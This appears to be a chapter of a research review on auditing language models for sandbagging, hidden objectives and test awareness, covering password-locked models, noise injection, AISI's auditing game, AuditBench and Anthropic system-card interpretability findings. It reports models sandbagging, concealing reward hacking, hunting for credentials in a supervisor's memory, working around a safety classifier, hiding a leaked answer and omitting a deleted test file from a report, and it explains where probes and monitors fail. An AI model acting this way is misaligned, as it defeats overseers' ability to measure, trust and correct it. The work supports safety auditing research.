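### Unlocking a hidden ability

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines when a capability is hidden. A model exhibits a capability if it answers typical questions well. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt, other than one that supplies the skill itself (for example, by including a French dictionary in a translation test), would get it to give those answers. The capability is hidden from an evaluator who doesn't know any such prompt.

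Few natural examples of models with hidden abilities are known, so Greenblatt and colleagues made their own. A password-locked model performs well only when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise performs like a much weaker model. The difference between its scores with and without the password shows exactly how much ability is hidden. The researchers tried to recover that ability by training the model further without the password.

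On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single correct solution recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice tasks needed a few hundred examples, probably because each one contains so little information. Training on one branch of mathematics also unlocked the others, and training on either mathematics or code carried over to the other.

The quality of the examples made a large difference. Locked models trained on a weaker model's solutions recovered only part of their ability, however many solutions they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of an evaluation in which Anthropic trained Claude 3 on answers from an earlier Claude. An evaluator could face the same problem with a model whose hidden skills exceed those of anyone available to write examples. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which requires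 a way to recognise correct answers but no examples. It worked well for code but poorly for mathematics, where the locked model was initially so weak that it almost never produced a correct answer to reward.

These experiments measured how well training recovers a hidden capability. Detecting whether a model has one is harder, since its score can also rise because the training taught it a new capability, and evaluators can't tell which happened from the model's behavior alone.

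### Noise as a detector

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, proposed a way to tell sandbagging from ordinary weakness. They added random numbers to a model's weights and tested it again. Random damage should make an honest model worse. In a sandbagging model, it may break whatever holds the score down before it breaks the skill, and then the score goes up. They measured this with an improvement ratio:

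φ = m / b

where b is the model's accuracy without noise and m is the best accuracy it reaches with noise. The method needs permission to change the weights but no understanding of them.

For models doing their best, φ averaged between 1.00 and 1.14, depending on the model and the test. For sandbagging models, it averaged between 1.18 and 10.3. φ gets very large when the starting score is close to zero. A simple classifier using only φ identified whether a model was sandbagging with 96.2% accuracy on models left out of its training.

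Most of these models were sandbagging because a prompt told them to. In the most realistic case, Mistral Large had no such instruction, but while working through some files it found a developer's note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics. Its accuracy on 30 problems was about two-thirds, and adding the right noise raised it to 100%.

Even an honest model can have a φ slightly above 1, because each test tries about 100 strengths of noise with five random draws each and keeps the best score. The best of some 500 attempts will usually be a little above the starting score by luck, especially on a short test. A method that relies on this ratio therefore needs a large gap between honest and dishonest models. That gap shrank when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tried the method on models built to be hard to catch.

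### The AISI auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) reports the most demanding test of sandbagging detection so far. A red team at AISI prepared five models, two of which, Cedar and Oak, sandbagged. A blue team of three or four people had to identify which models sandbagged without knowing how the red team had made them. The blue team could compare the models with one small model that it knew to be honest, but not with each other.

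The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run deception probes, then another 80 in which it could also train the models. To win, it had to assign every sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every honest model at most 50%.

| Model | Sandbagging? | Blue team's probability, first phase | After training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
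| Oak | Yes, on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team caught one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly accused all three honest ones. It also wrote that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. With training access, it again caught one sandbagging model and wrongly accused two of the honest ones. Taylor and colleagues note that some of the team's probabilities are probably exaggerated because the rules rewarded confident answers.

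These counts give very little information about rates. If a method catches one sandbagging model out of two, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 1% to 99%. To show with the same confidence that a method's false-alarm rate is below 5%, researchers would need to run it on 59 honest models without a false alarm. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models (five here and five in an earlier trial) and one blue team are too few to estimate any detection rate. The game does show clearly how each method failed.

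**Black-box tests.** In the trial game, where the models were simpler, reading transcripts caught one of two sandbagging models and raised no false alarms. In the final game, the blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's answers but a great deal in the honest models' answers. An AI agent helping to read transcripts interpreted Baobab's 49.9% score on a science test as a sign that the model was aiming for a score that looked unremarkable. The blue team distrusted Yew, a copy of the small trusted model padded to look larger, largely because it performed worse than expected for its apparent size.

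Prompting was no better at identifying sandbagging models. The blue team tried many prompts on each model, expecting a sandbagging model to improve more than an honest one. Oak improved by 8 points on the hacking challenges, but Cedar improved less than Yew. Even irrelevant prompts sometimes raised an honest model's score, and the blue team never found a principled way to separate suspicious gains from harmless ones.

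**White-box tests.** Deception probes were arguably the best method in the first phase. The blue team trained them on activations from models told to play an honest or a dishonest character. The probes gave Cedar clearly raised scores across many tasks, more consistently than they did for any other model. The blue team would have done somewhat better if it had relied on them.

The blue team had reasons not to rely on the probes. Baobab and Oak both had a harmless habit of using double negatives, which set off the probes. Maple's scores looked high only because the blue team had compared them with too small a set of ordinary conversations, and the effect disappeared with a larger set. Oak's probe didn't respond to the model's sandbagging at all. The blue team discovered this when it asked Oak to underperform and the probe's score did not rise, a simple check that any evaluator could copy.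 After the game, Taylor and colleagues trained another probe specifically on sandbagging, but it was no more useful.

After the game, they also tried adding noise to the models. The improvement ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where Cedar and Oak sandbagged and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. The ranges overlapped too much to classify a model with any confidence. Tice and colleagues had found ratios of 3.1 and 5.0 in two password-locked models, so noise can expose some trained sandbagging, but whether it does apparently depends a good deal on how the model learned to sandbag.

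The blue team's most effective method was to train a model on one correct solution to a task and see how much its score rose. This fully restored Cedar's performance. It would also have raised Oak's score on hacking challenges by about 35 points, but the blue team ran out of time before trying it there. But the same training raised Baobab's score on the science test by 10 points and the trusted reference model's score on a reasoning test by 10 points. Training Oak on a different task didn't help, because Oak sandbagged so selectively.

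Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. A developer who trains every model on a few good solutions before measuring it will get a higher and more accurate score whether or not the model was sandbagging. I find this the most useful result of the game for a scaling policy, because a capability threshold depends on the model's score, not the reason for it. Training on a few good solutions would have been enough to measure Cedar correctly.

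One difficulty is that, for open-ended work such as research, there may be nobody who can write a good solution. Another is that a model that recognises training might perform well in training and still underperform elsewhere. A developer would also want to know if a model had underperformed on purpose, since that would be a reason to distrust its other test results.

Work from 2026 is more favourable to white-box detection. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports flagging a sandbagging version of Google's Gemma-2 from its activations alone, on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Without its trigger, that model's accuracy was close to random, so it was a much cruder case than Cedar. *Telling FIBS* (2026) claims that probes effectively detect sabotage and catch deception that a model doesn't put into words. However, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability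 via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites evidence that probes vary between models, which matches the blue team's experience with Oak.

### Looking for a hidden goal

Unlike an auditor looking for sandbagging, who knows what to look for, an auditor looking for a hidden goal has to find out what the goal is.

Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues ran the best-known audit of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the grader was meant to reward, and to conceal this objective. Three of four teams found the objective without being told what it was, which shows that people can find a concealed goal, at least when they know there is one. Unlike Taylor and colleagues' game, the exercise included no honest models designed to mislead the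 auditors, so it is a poor guide to how often such an audit would accuse an honest model.

Audits by people are also hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer can't take part again. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. One version quietly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy. Another gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. The researchers planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

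The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In each run it could chat with the target and use one extra tool, then it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The best tools were black-box. One gives the model raw text to continue instead of a conversation. Another asks it to write the user's next message instead of its own, a technique from the audit by Marks and colleagues. A third forces the model's reply to begin with words the auditor chose. These tools barely changed the success rate on their own, but they raised it to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% when a second AI model generated many varied prompts for them.

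The white-box tools included steering, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about activations without seeing the text they came from. One question in *Telling FIBS* is "Did the assistant respond truthfully?" How much these tools helped depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. The table shows the average change in success rate, in percentage points, when the auditor had a white-box tool in addition to chat.

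| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Milder training against confession | Stronger training against confession |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Example conversations | Less than 1 either way | −3.8 |

White-box tools helped most on the easiest targets and made results somewhat worse on the hardest, where black-box tools also worked poorly. On models that learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, no tool of either kind raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points. This pattern is worrying for anyone who wants to use these tools on a model that conceals its goals well.

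A tool can lower the auditor's success rate by misleading it. The worst one added a steering direction meant to make the model more honest, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. Steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the auditor spent its time investigating them. Other tools produced good evidence that the auditor failed to use. In one model that cheats on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder surfaced a feature about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and expect it to narrow as agents become more capable, so the low scores partly reflect the auditor's ability.

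The scores are also generous, because every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour and a test counts as a success if any one of ten guesses is correct. A developer who received ten guesses about a real model would not know whether any of them was right.

### What internals add to conversation

A white-box tool may seem to help only because it prompts the auditor to ask better questions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to rule this out. They trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model sees ten facts about a car and uses one to four of them to decide whether to buy it. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to confidently explain a false rule.

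An AI auditor saw ten decisions, sometimes along with the output of one tool, and had to predict other decisions by the same model. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much the tool can help:

0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Acc is the best accuracy that any auditor could reach with the evidence in brackets. D is the set of decisions already seen, V is the model's own explanation and W is the tool's output. I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much information W adds about the next decision, Y, for someone who already has D, V and the new input X. If the model has truthfully explained its rule, even a perfect tool would add almost nothing.

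The results fit this reasoning. When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, the best white-box methods raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. These were gradient methods, which estimate how much the decision would change if each fact changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs and the logit lens (which translates activations in the middle of a model into the words it would predict from them) gave no reliable benefit.

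Zhong and colleagues looked into why and found that the gradient scores mostly reflected which facts drove the decision, while the other tools mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt and their values. For example, if a car is red, a feature for "red" will be active whether or not colour affects the model's decision. An automated search through 78 further experiments found only modest improvements on the gradient methods.

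The gain of 3 to 5 points is small, but it came in the situation that matters most for an audit, where the model's self-reports are missing or false. Together with the AuditBench results, this suggests giving auditors white-box tools after they have tried the less resource-intensive black-box ones, and mainly when they have reason to doubt the model's self-reports.

### The case for sparse autoencoders

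Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model in AuditBench and no reliable benefit in *Pando*. After the AISI game, Taylor and colleagues ran them on Cedar and Oak and found active features for programming errors, hedging and refusal, which might suggest sandbagging. But on the same tests, the most active feature in the original Llama model, which was not sandbagging, was labelled "explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request", although the model wasn't refusing anything. An auditor who saw that feature in an unfamiliar model could easily have concluded that it was sandbagging. The researchers remained divided on whether sparse autoencoders would have helped the blue team.

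A natural defence of sparse autoencoders is that they are for discovery, not for detecting a target the auditor already knows. *Pando* is a hard test for them by this standard, because its auditor had a list of the ten facts that might matter and only had to pick the right ones.

In AuditBench, a sparse autoencoder helped an auditor discover a planted bias. One group of models is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On one of these models, the auditor found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. Features about AI governance and criticism of government led the auditor to ask about AI policy until the bias showed. However, the activation oracle led to success in 14 of 16 runs on the same model, and two of the black-box tools each led to success in 15 of 16.

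I think this defence is reasonable but not yet well supported. AuditBench is a discovery task, since the auditor doesn't know which behaviour it is looking for, yet sparse autoencoders still added little on average. The strongest remaining argument for the defence is that the auditor was a small model that often failed to use good leads. A stronger auditor might make more discoveries from the same features, which researchers could test by rerunning the benchmark.

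### How realistic planted flaws are

Developers want to know how well these methods would detect flaws that nobody planted, but planted flaws differ from natural ones in ways that could make them easier or harder to find.

They may be easier because the training that creates them is so narrow. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' activations before and after this kind of training. As Sheshadri and colleagues describe the work, an AI agent that could see the difference inferred the subject of the training much more accurately than one that could only prompt the model. The comparison is simple. Researchers run both versions of the model on ordinary text that has nothing to do with the planted behaviour, and average the difference:

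δ = average of (h after − h before)

If the training covered only one subject, δ points towards that subject and researchers can translate it into words. Training a commercial model changes thousands of things at once, and an average over all of them would probably reveal much less about any single one.

Password-locking may also be easier to undo than natural concealment. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with very small models and found that unlocking took two to four times as many examples when they built in the lock from the start of training instead of adding it at the end. That is still few, but a real model's hidden skill might also be less prominent than one researchers deliberately strengthened before hiding it.

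Other differences make planted flaws harder to find. The AISI red team trained sandbagging directly into its models, so the models didn't need to reason about it. A model without this training might have to work out when to underperform and by how much, and an evaluator could notice that in its written reasoning, as happened with Mistral Large. Taylor and colleagues also suspect that their models had little internal concept of themselves as sandbagging. If so, white-box tools had less to detect than they would in a model that was deliberately underperforming.

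Planting a flaw can also damage the rest of the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 of the *Pando* models. In ordinary conversation, these scored 86% of what the original Gemma model scored, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's. When Wang and colleagues planted the same rules with a gentler training method, the logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. Some of the poor results for white-box tools may therefore come from damaged test models, although this correlation does not show that the damage was the cause.

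They then built their own models with more realistic flaws (racial, gender and age bias in medical reasoning) and had an AI auditor examine 163 of them. All three white-box tools, including sparse autoencoders, helped the auditor find racial bias, but honesty steering made it worse at finding age bias. Damage to the models' abilities also had inconsistent effects. Models with racial bias revealed more of it when they had kept more of their medical knowledge, while those with gender bias revealed less of it when they had kept more of their conversational ability. So researchers can't simply correct for the damage by assuming that real models are easier to read. These models also showed almost none of the traces that narrow training had left in others, so careful training can avoid at least that problem.

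Audit results seem to depend heavily on the training recipe. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) planted three harmless quirks in a small open model, using up to seven recipes for each, and found, in Wang and colleagues' summary, that results depended strongly and unpredictably on the recipe. In AuditBench, the same tools helped with one recipe and hurt with another. A developer whose audit catches a planted flaw has therefore shown only that the audit works for that recipe. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing on many recipes, because nobody knows which one produces models most like future frontier models.

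Some recent test cases are more realistic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* includes a version of OLMo 3 that often learned to game the grader instead of solving the problem while being trained on programming tasks. The method's highest scores on this model came from prompts that describe how an automated grader works, where one would expect such a model to behave differently. This is only one model, but it acquired its flaw in a way that could occur in a developer's own training.

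*Would this change your answer?* (2026) considers it unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will also help with natural ones. It tests explanations of natural behaviour with counterfactual experiments. An explanation implies that some change to the prompt would change the model's answer, so researchers can make that change and check whether the answer changes. They can score a tool by how much it improves an AI predictor's forecasts of the results. This gives them known results to score against without planting anything, but only for behaviour they can bring out with a prompt. A model that sandbags as well as Cedar did might never reveal its sandbagging in such an experiment.

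## What Anthropic has found inside its models before release

Developers of commercial models don't know in advance what flaws to look for, as they would if a flaw had been planted, but they can inspect the internals freely. Anthropic publishes some of its findings in system cards, the test reports that accompany its models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, researchers compared sparse autoencoder features at several checkpoints from post-training, the phase that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 notes that they saw a dramatic increase in evaluation awareness on alignment tests.

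Anthropic put these tools to more uses in later system cards. Its *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 describes monitoring features when the model deceived by omission. For Opus 4.6, in February 2026, researchers also used attribution graphs and plain-language descriptions of activations to explain particular oddities. In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described the company's first large-scale monitoring of features during training. Anthropic introduced more detailed measurements of evaluation awareness in the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after finding that Mythos 5, like Opus 4.8, often recognised tests without always mentioning it.

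### Suppressing the signs of a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. To estimate how much better, Anthropic weakens the internal signs of recognition and runs the tests again. For Opus 4.6, researchers recorded activations on pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt described the assistant as undergoing testing in a simulated conversation, and the second described it as having a conversation. Subtracting the second set of activations from the first gave a direction at every layer. The researchers then steered against this direction at a strength of 0.1, where 1 matched the average size of activations in the model's middle layer. At strengths much above 0.1, the model produced garbled or unusual text. The researchers built three more directions, two from other prompts about evaluation and one from a contrast between fictional and real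 scenarios. As controls, they used directions from contrasts unrelated to testing, such as a train arriving at or leaving a station.

Only the testing-versus-conversation vector made much difference. When Anthropic suppressed it, Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved moderately more in automated audits, in which another AI model puts the target through many invented scenarios. Its rate of misaligned behaviour rose above the ordinary rates of Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but stayed below that of Sonnet 4.5. The largest increases were in helping users with misuse and in following harmful system prompts. Three other tests gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it almost never did so, whichever vector was used.

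Anthropic offers two explanations. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than it was in tests. Alternatively, the model may spot malicious requests partly by suspecting a test, in which case suppressing that suspicion disables a safeguard that would still work with real users. The second explanation fits the pattern a little better, because if the model had behaved well only because it was being tested, one might expect blackmail and sabotage to increase too once it stopped recognising the test.

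But Opus 4.6 probably still recognised the blackmail test. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each of the model's answers and used a second model to describe the activations at each token. They counted an answer as showing unspoken awareness if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned being evaluated. Suppression nearly eliminated spoken awareness and substantially reduced unspoken awareness, but the unspoken rate remained fairly high. A near-zero blackmail rate under these conditions is weak evidence about what Opus 4.6 would do if it believed the situation was real.

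Researchers repeated the study on an early version of Mythos Preview with three new vectors, for recognising a test, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. Suppression again raised misaligned behaviour moderately, mostly in cooperation with misuse, and the rate again stayed below the ordinary rate of earlier models, here Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Deception scores also rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10, even with steering. In Opus 4.7, suppression reportedly raised deception by more than it had in earlier models. That increase would be harder to explain as the loss of a useful suspicion, because a model can be honest without being suspicious of its user.

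### Features active during unauthorised actions

The best-documented white-box study in the Mythos Preview card began after people noticed that early versions of the model sometimes took destructive or unauthorised actions to finish a task. In one session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model had no credentials to sign with. When the user insisted that the model had done this before, it searched the file system for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the live memory of the program supervising it.

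Researchers examined this session with a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. A feature for security risks and data leaks activated when the model first inspected running processes and strengthened during the memory scan. A feature for unsafe or risky code peaked when the model proposed tools that could copy the supervisor's memory. Anthropic concludes that the model represented these actions as unsafe or as crossing a boundary, but that the features and verbal descriptions don't clearly show that it represented them as wrong.

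Feature labels alone can make a model's behaviour look worse than the full evidence supports. In one session, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission into a script. The model left the permission out but added a place where the user could insert it later. Features for secrecy and policy violation were active as it wrote, but the verbal descriptions of its activations presented the workaround as a legitimate way to meet the request. Anthropic interprets the features as representing the circumvention of a check, without any judgement that circumventing it was wrong.

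Examining the model's internals added more in one case where it was unclear whether the model had acted on purpose. The model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, saw the answer, and submitted it without disclosing the leak. No worrying feature was active when it wrote the search, which suggests an accident. Features for cheating and for having privileged information became active once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion were active when it widened its confidence interval to look less exact. The model's written reasoning already showed the cover-up, as it aimed for an interval that was "tight but not implausibly tight". Anthropic saw this kind of concealment in a few transcripts from earlier versions but not in the final model.

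To test whether such features affect behaviour, researchers cut off the credential-hunting transcript before the search and sampled new continuations while steering with the "unsafe and risky code" feature. Suppressing the feature reduced credential hunting, and the model tended to pursue the task by ordinary means instead. Amplifying it also reduced credential hunting, because the model refused to continue and flagged the task as unsafe. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour and stronger amplification then reduced it.

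Anthropic suggests that the feature carries both the idea of the action and a negative association with it. On this account, the idea becomes more available at low strength, and the association triggers refusal at high strength. Anthropic supports this by reporting that the ten emotion vectors closest to the feature were all negative. However, the closest had a cosine similarity of only 0.13, where 1 means the same direction, so the evidence for the negative association is tentative. The steering results themselves are a clear reason not to assume that less of a feature always makes a model safer.

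Researchers derive emotion vectors from stories about characters who feel a given emotion. Surprisingly, steering the model towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while steering it towards frustration or paranoia made it deliberate more and take fewer. In unsteered transcripts, vectors for positive emotions were also more active just before destructive actions than before harmless pauses to think. The first result is causal and the second correlational, and together they are stronger evidence than either alone.

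Researchers also used the same features to monitor training. They listed concepts in advance, including deception, reward hacking and distress, and found a feature for each. They periodically sampled training transcripts and flagged any in which a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. A Claude model grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded some, such as those where the model was only reading about deception. People then reviewed the most worrying groups. A threshold set this way will flag some transcripts however well the model behaves, so the system is useful for finding leads but can't measure how common misconduct is.

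One lead came from a training exercise that required the model to delete files. A bug had removed the deletion tool, so the model emptied the files instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as it considered this. The solution was valid, and a reviewer looking only at the outcome would have had little reason to object. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding an action the model internally represents as wrong could teach it to disregard restrictions elsewhere. The company says it sometimes corrected training problems that this monitoring exposed, but never used the features as a training signal. Doing so might have taught the model to misbehave without activating them.

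### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic produced the verbal descriptions of Mythos Preview's activations with a method designed to avoid a weakness of activation oracles. Researchers usually train an oracle on questions whose answers they already know, such as what language a text is in, so its training is limited to things someone knows how to label. The question can also lead the oracle. When researchers asked one about a request to bypass electronic locks, it invented a rationale about memorable brand names. Simple rewording also raised or lowered oracles' test scores by as much as 10%. The Opus 4.6 card also calls Anthropic's newer method an "activation oracle", but the company has since renamed it an "activation verbalizer".

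Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how Anthropic trains it. They make two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a description z. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the copy:

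loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

AR(z) is the activation that the reconstructor produces from z. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards a description more when the reconstruction is closer to the original activation. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a plain-language account of the work, explains that the design is indirect because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check a description directly.

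The researchers measure success by the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average activation and 1 if it reproduces every activation exactly. Training begins with a warm-up on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guesses what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a text snippet. The warm-up brings the score to 0.3 or 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

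A fluent description can still be false, because the loss rewards neither truth nor readability. In some early runs without the warm-up, the descriptions became garbled as the score rose. The readability comes from the warm-up and from a penalty that keeps the verbalizer close to its earlier behavior. Since the warm-up consists of one Claude model's guesses about another model's thoughts, it may also have introduced biases that nobody has studied carefully.

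The loss can also reward false claims that are close to the truth. When the text was about Korean royal history, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Such a detail can still help the reconstructor by pointing it towards the right subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting claims one at a time. Deleting true claims damaged the copies most, but deleting false claims on a related subject did more damage than deleting false claims on an unrelated one. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the copies improved. A high reconstruction score therefore does not mean that the claims in a description are true.

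Researchers can check the verbalizer's claims about the input text against that text, but they have no such check for a claim that the model is planning to mislead a grader, which is the kind of claim a safety auditor cares about. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it could use a hint in the activation to infer something the original model never inferred. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for their themes, giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, and confirming anything important by another method.

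Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the model's internal activity mentioned that language long before the model began writing in it, which suggested a fixation on the user's supposed native language. Researchers suspected faulty training examples and later found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had been left in the original language. Because the training data confirmed the explanation, the descriptions did not have to be conclusive.

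In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a simple sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that, and an attribution graph supported this. References to deception appeared only at the misreported answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

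There is also some causal evidence that written descriptions of a model's activations capture what influences its behaviour. In one experiment, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers took a description of an activation that mentioned the reward, changed "reward" to "penalty", and used the reconstructor to turn both versions back into activations. Steering the model with the difference between the two made it give odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so the original description had apparently captured something that influenced the choice. The behaviour was fragile, however, and did not seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

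The method also did well on a version of the audit by Marks and colleagues, in which a model conceals that it exploits the biases of the system grading it. AI auditors with a natural language autoencoder could identify this root cause without access to the model's training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The researchers read from a layer just before the model's midpoint because earlier work had located the relevant feature there, but an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. Autoencoders trained two-thirds of the way through the model, the depth used for most of the paper's other tests, mentioned individual biases but missed the concept that connected them.

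Compute also limits the method. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for longer transcripts, and many transcripts from real audits are longer. Training is compute-intensive too. For Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 data-centre graphics processors. Probes and sparse autoencoders remain more practical for monitoring a whole training run.

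### How often models recognise tests

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the descriptions to measure how often Opus 4.6 recognised an evaluation without mentioning it. They selected 50 random tokens from each response in seven alignment tests and nine capability tests, and counted the model as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. By this measure, the model was aware in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 tests. On seven of those ten, it never mentioned being tested. It mentioned being tested in more than 5% of transcripts only on the blackmail test.

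The 5% threshold comes from a comparison with real use. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts (4%) in which Anthropic staff used Claude for programming, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. That result is consistent with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%, so a test slightly above 5% may not differ from ordinary use. Flagging a transcript on the basis of any one of 50 descriptions also magnifies small errors, much as a long run of turns does for a probe. Independent errors in one description per thousand would flag about 5% of transcripts.

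There is better evidence that the measure tracks something real. It rose when researchers steered Opus 4.6 towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered against it, on all six tests they tried, including two where the model never mentioned being tested. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to sound more like real requests. A chemistry exam question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences could have been noise. The researchers claim only that the measure moves in the right direction, so a reading of 20% doesn't mean the model believed it was in a test 20% of the time.

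The results for Mythos Preview are similar, though they are measured by turn rather than by transcript. After researchers removed audit scenarios that openly mentioned testing, 7.6% of the model's remaining turns showed evaluation awareness, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. About 29% of the conversations contained some unspoken awareness. In ordinary programming sessions, only seven of about 2,700 turns did. Anthropic cautions that this comparison may make the method look more reliable than it is, because real conversations with higher stakes might produce more false alarms than programming does. A simpler probe for evaluation awareness was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbal descriptions.

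Some kinds of scenario produced much more unspoken awareness of being tested than others, including those that threaten the model with shutdown and those that give it a lot of autonomy in a high-stakes situation. These are among the situations where developers most want to know how a model really behaves. Anthropic saw no obvious difference between the model's alignment scores on these scenarios and on others, which is mildly reassuring. But this compares different scenarios, so it can't show how the model would have acted in the same scenario if it hadn't recognised the test.

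All these figures could be too low. On the blackmail test, the measure detected less awareness than Opus 4.6 stated openly, so it missed cases that were visible in the transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute this mainly to sampling, since a remark about being tested takes up a small part of an answer thousands of tokens long. But even the descriptions of tokens next to such remarks often did not mention a test, so sampling more tokens would not entirely solve the problem.

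### Claude models as judges of Claude

A further weakness is that other Claude models do much of the evaluating. For Opus 4.6, a version of Opus 4.5 without its usual safeguards conducted and scored the automated audits. Sonnet 4.5 looked for sandbagging in the transcripts of dangerous-capability tests. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it describes, and another Claude model often grades its output. If these models share a blind spot, their agreement provides little assurance. For example, they might all miss a flaw that came from common training data.

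Human checks reduce this risk but don't eliminate it. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automated grader on 97%. The method flagged only 4% of the programming sessions, so false alarms on ordinary text must be much rarer than the 3% disagreement rate might suggest. They could still be more common on test questions, where the grader has to distinguish descriptions that mention an evaluation from those that only mention the format of an exam.

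The verbalizer may also fail in ways specific to its close relationship with the target. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to put some of its own information into words, such as the trigger of a planted backdoor, even though a mechanistic tool could detect it. But they also argue that a verbalizer might report honestly about a dishonest model, because its training rewards a complete account of each activation. Both arguments are speculative, but a model organism with a known backdoor would be a fair test of the first.

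Different tools sometimes give conflicting results. Mythos Preview once deleted a test file despite instructions not to modify test files, and did not mention the deletion in its report. The verbal descriptions referred to a grader on about 10% of the tokens, but sparse autoencoder features showed no sign of one. Anthropic trusted the descriptions and suggested that the autoencoder was too small to have a suitable feature. This is plausible, partly because the system prompt had mentioned a reward, but confirming it would require a further test. Anthropic did not test whether the reasoning about a grader had influenced the model's behavior.

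### Effects on training, release and capability thresholds

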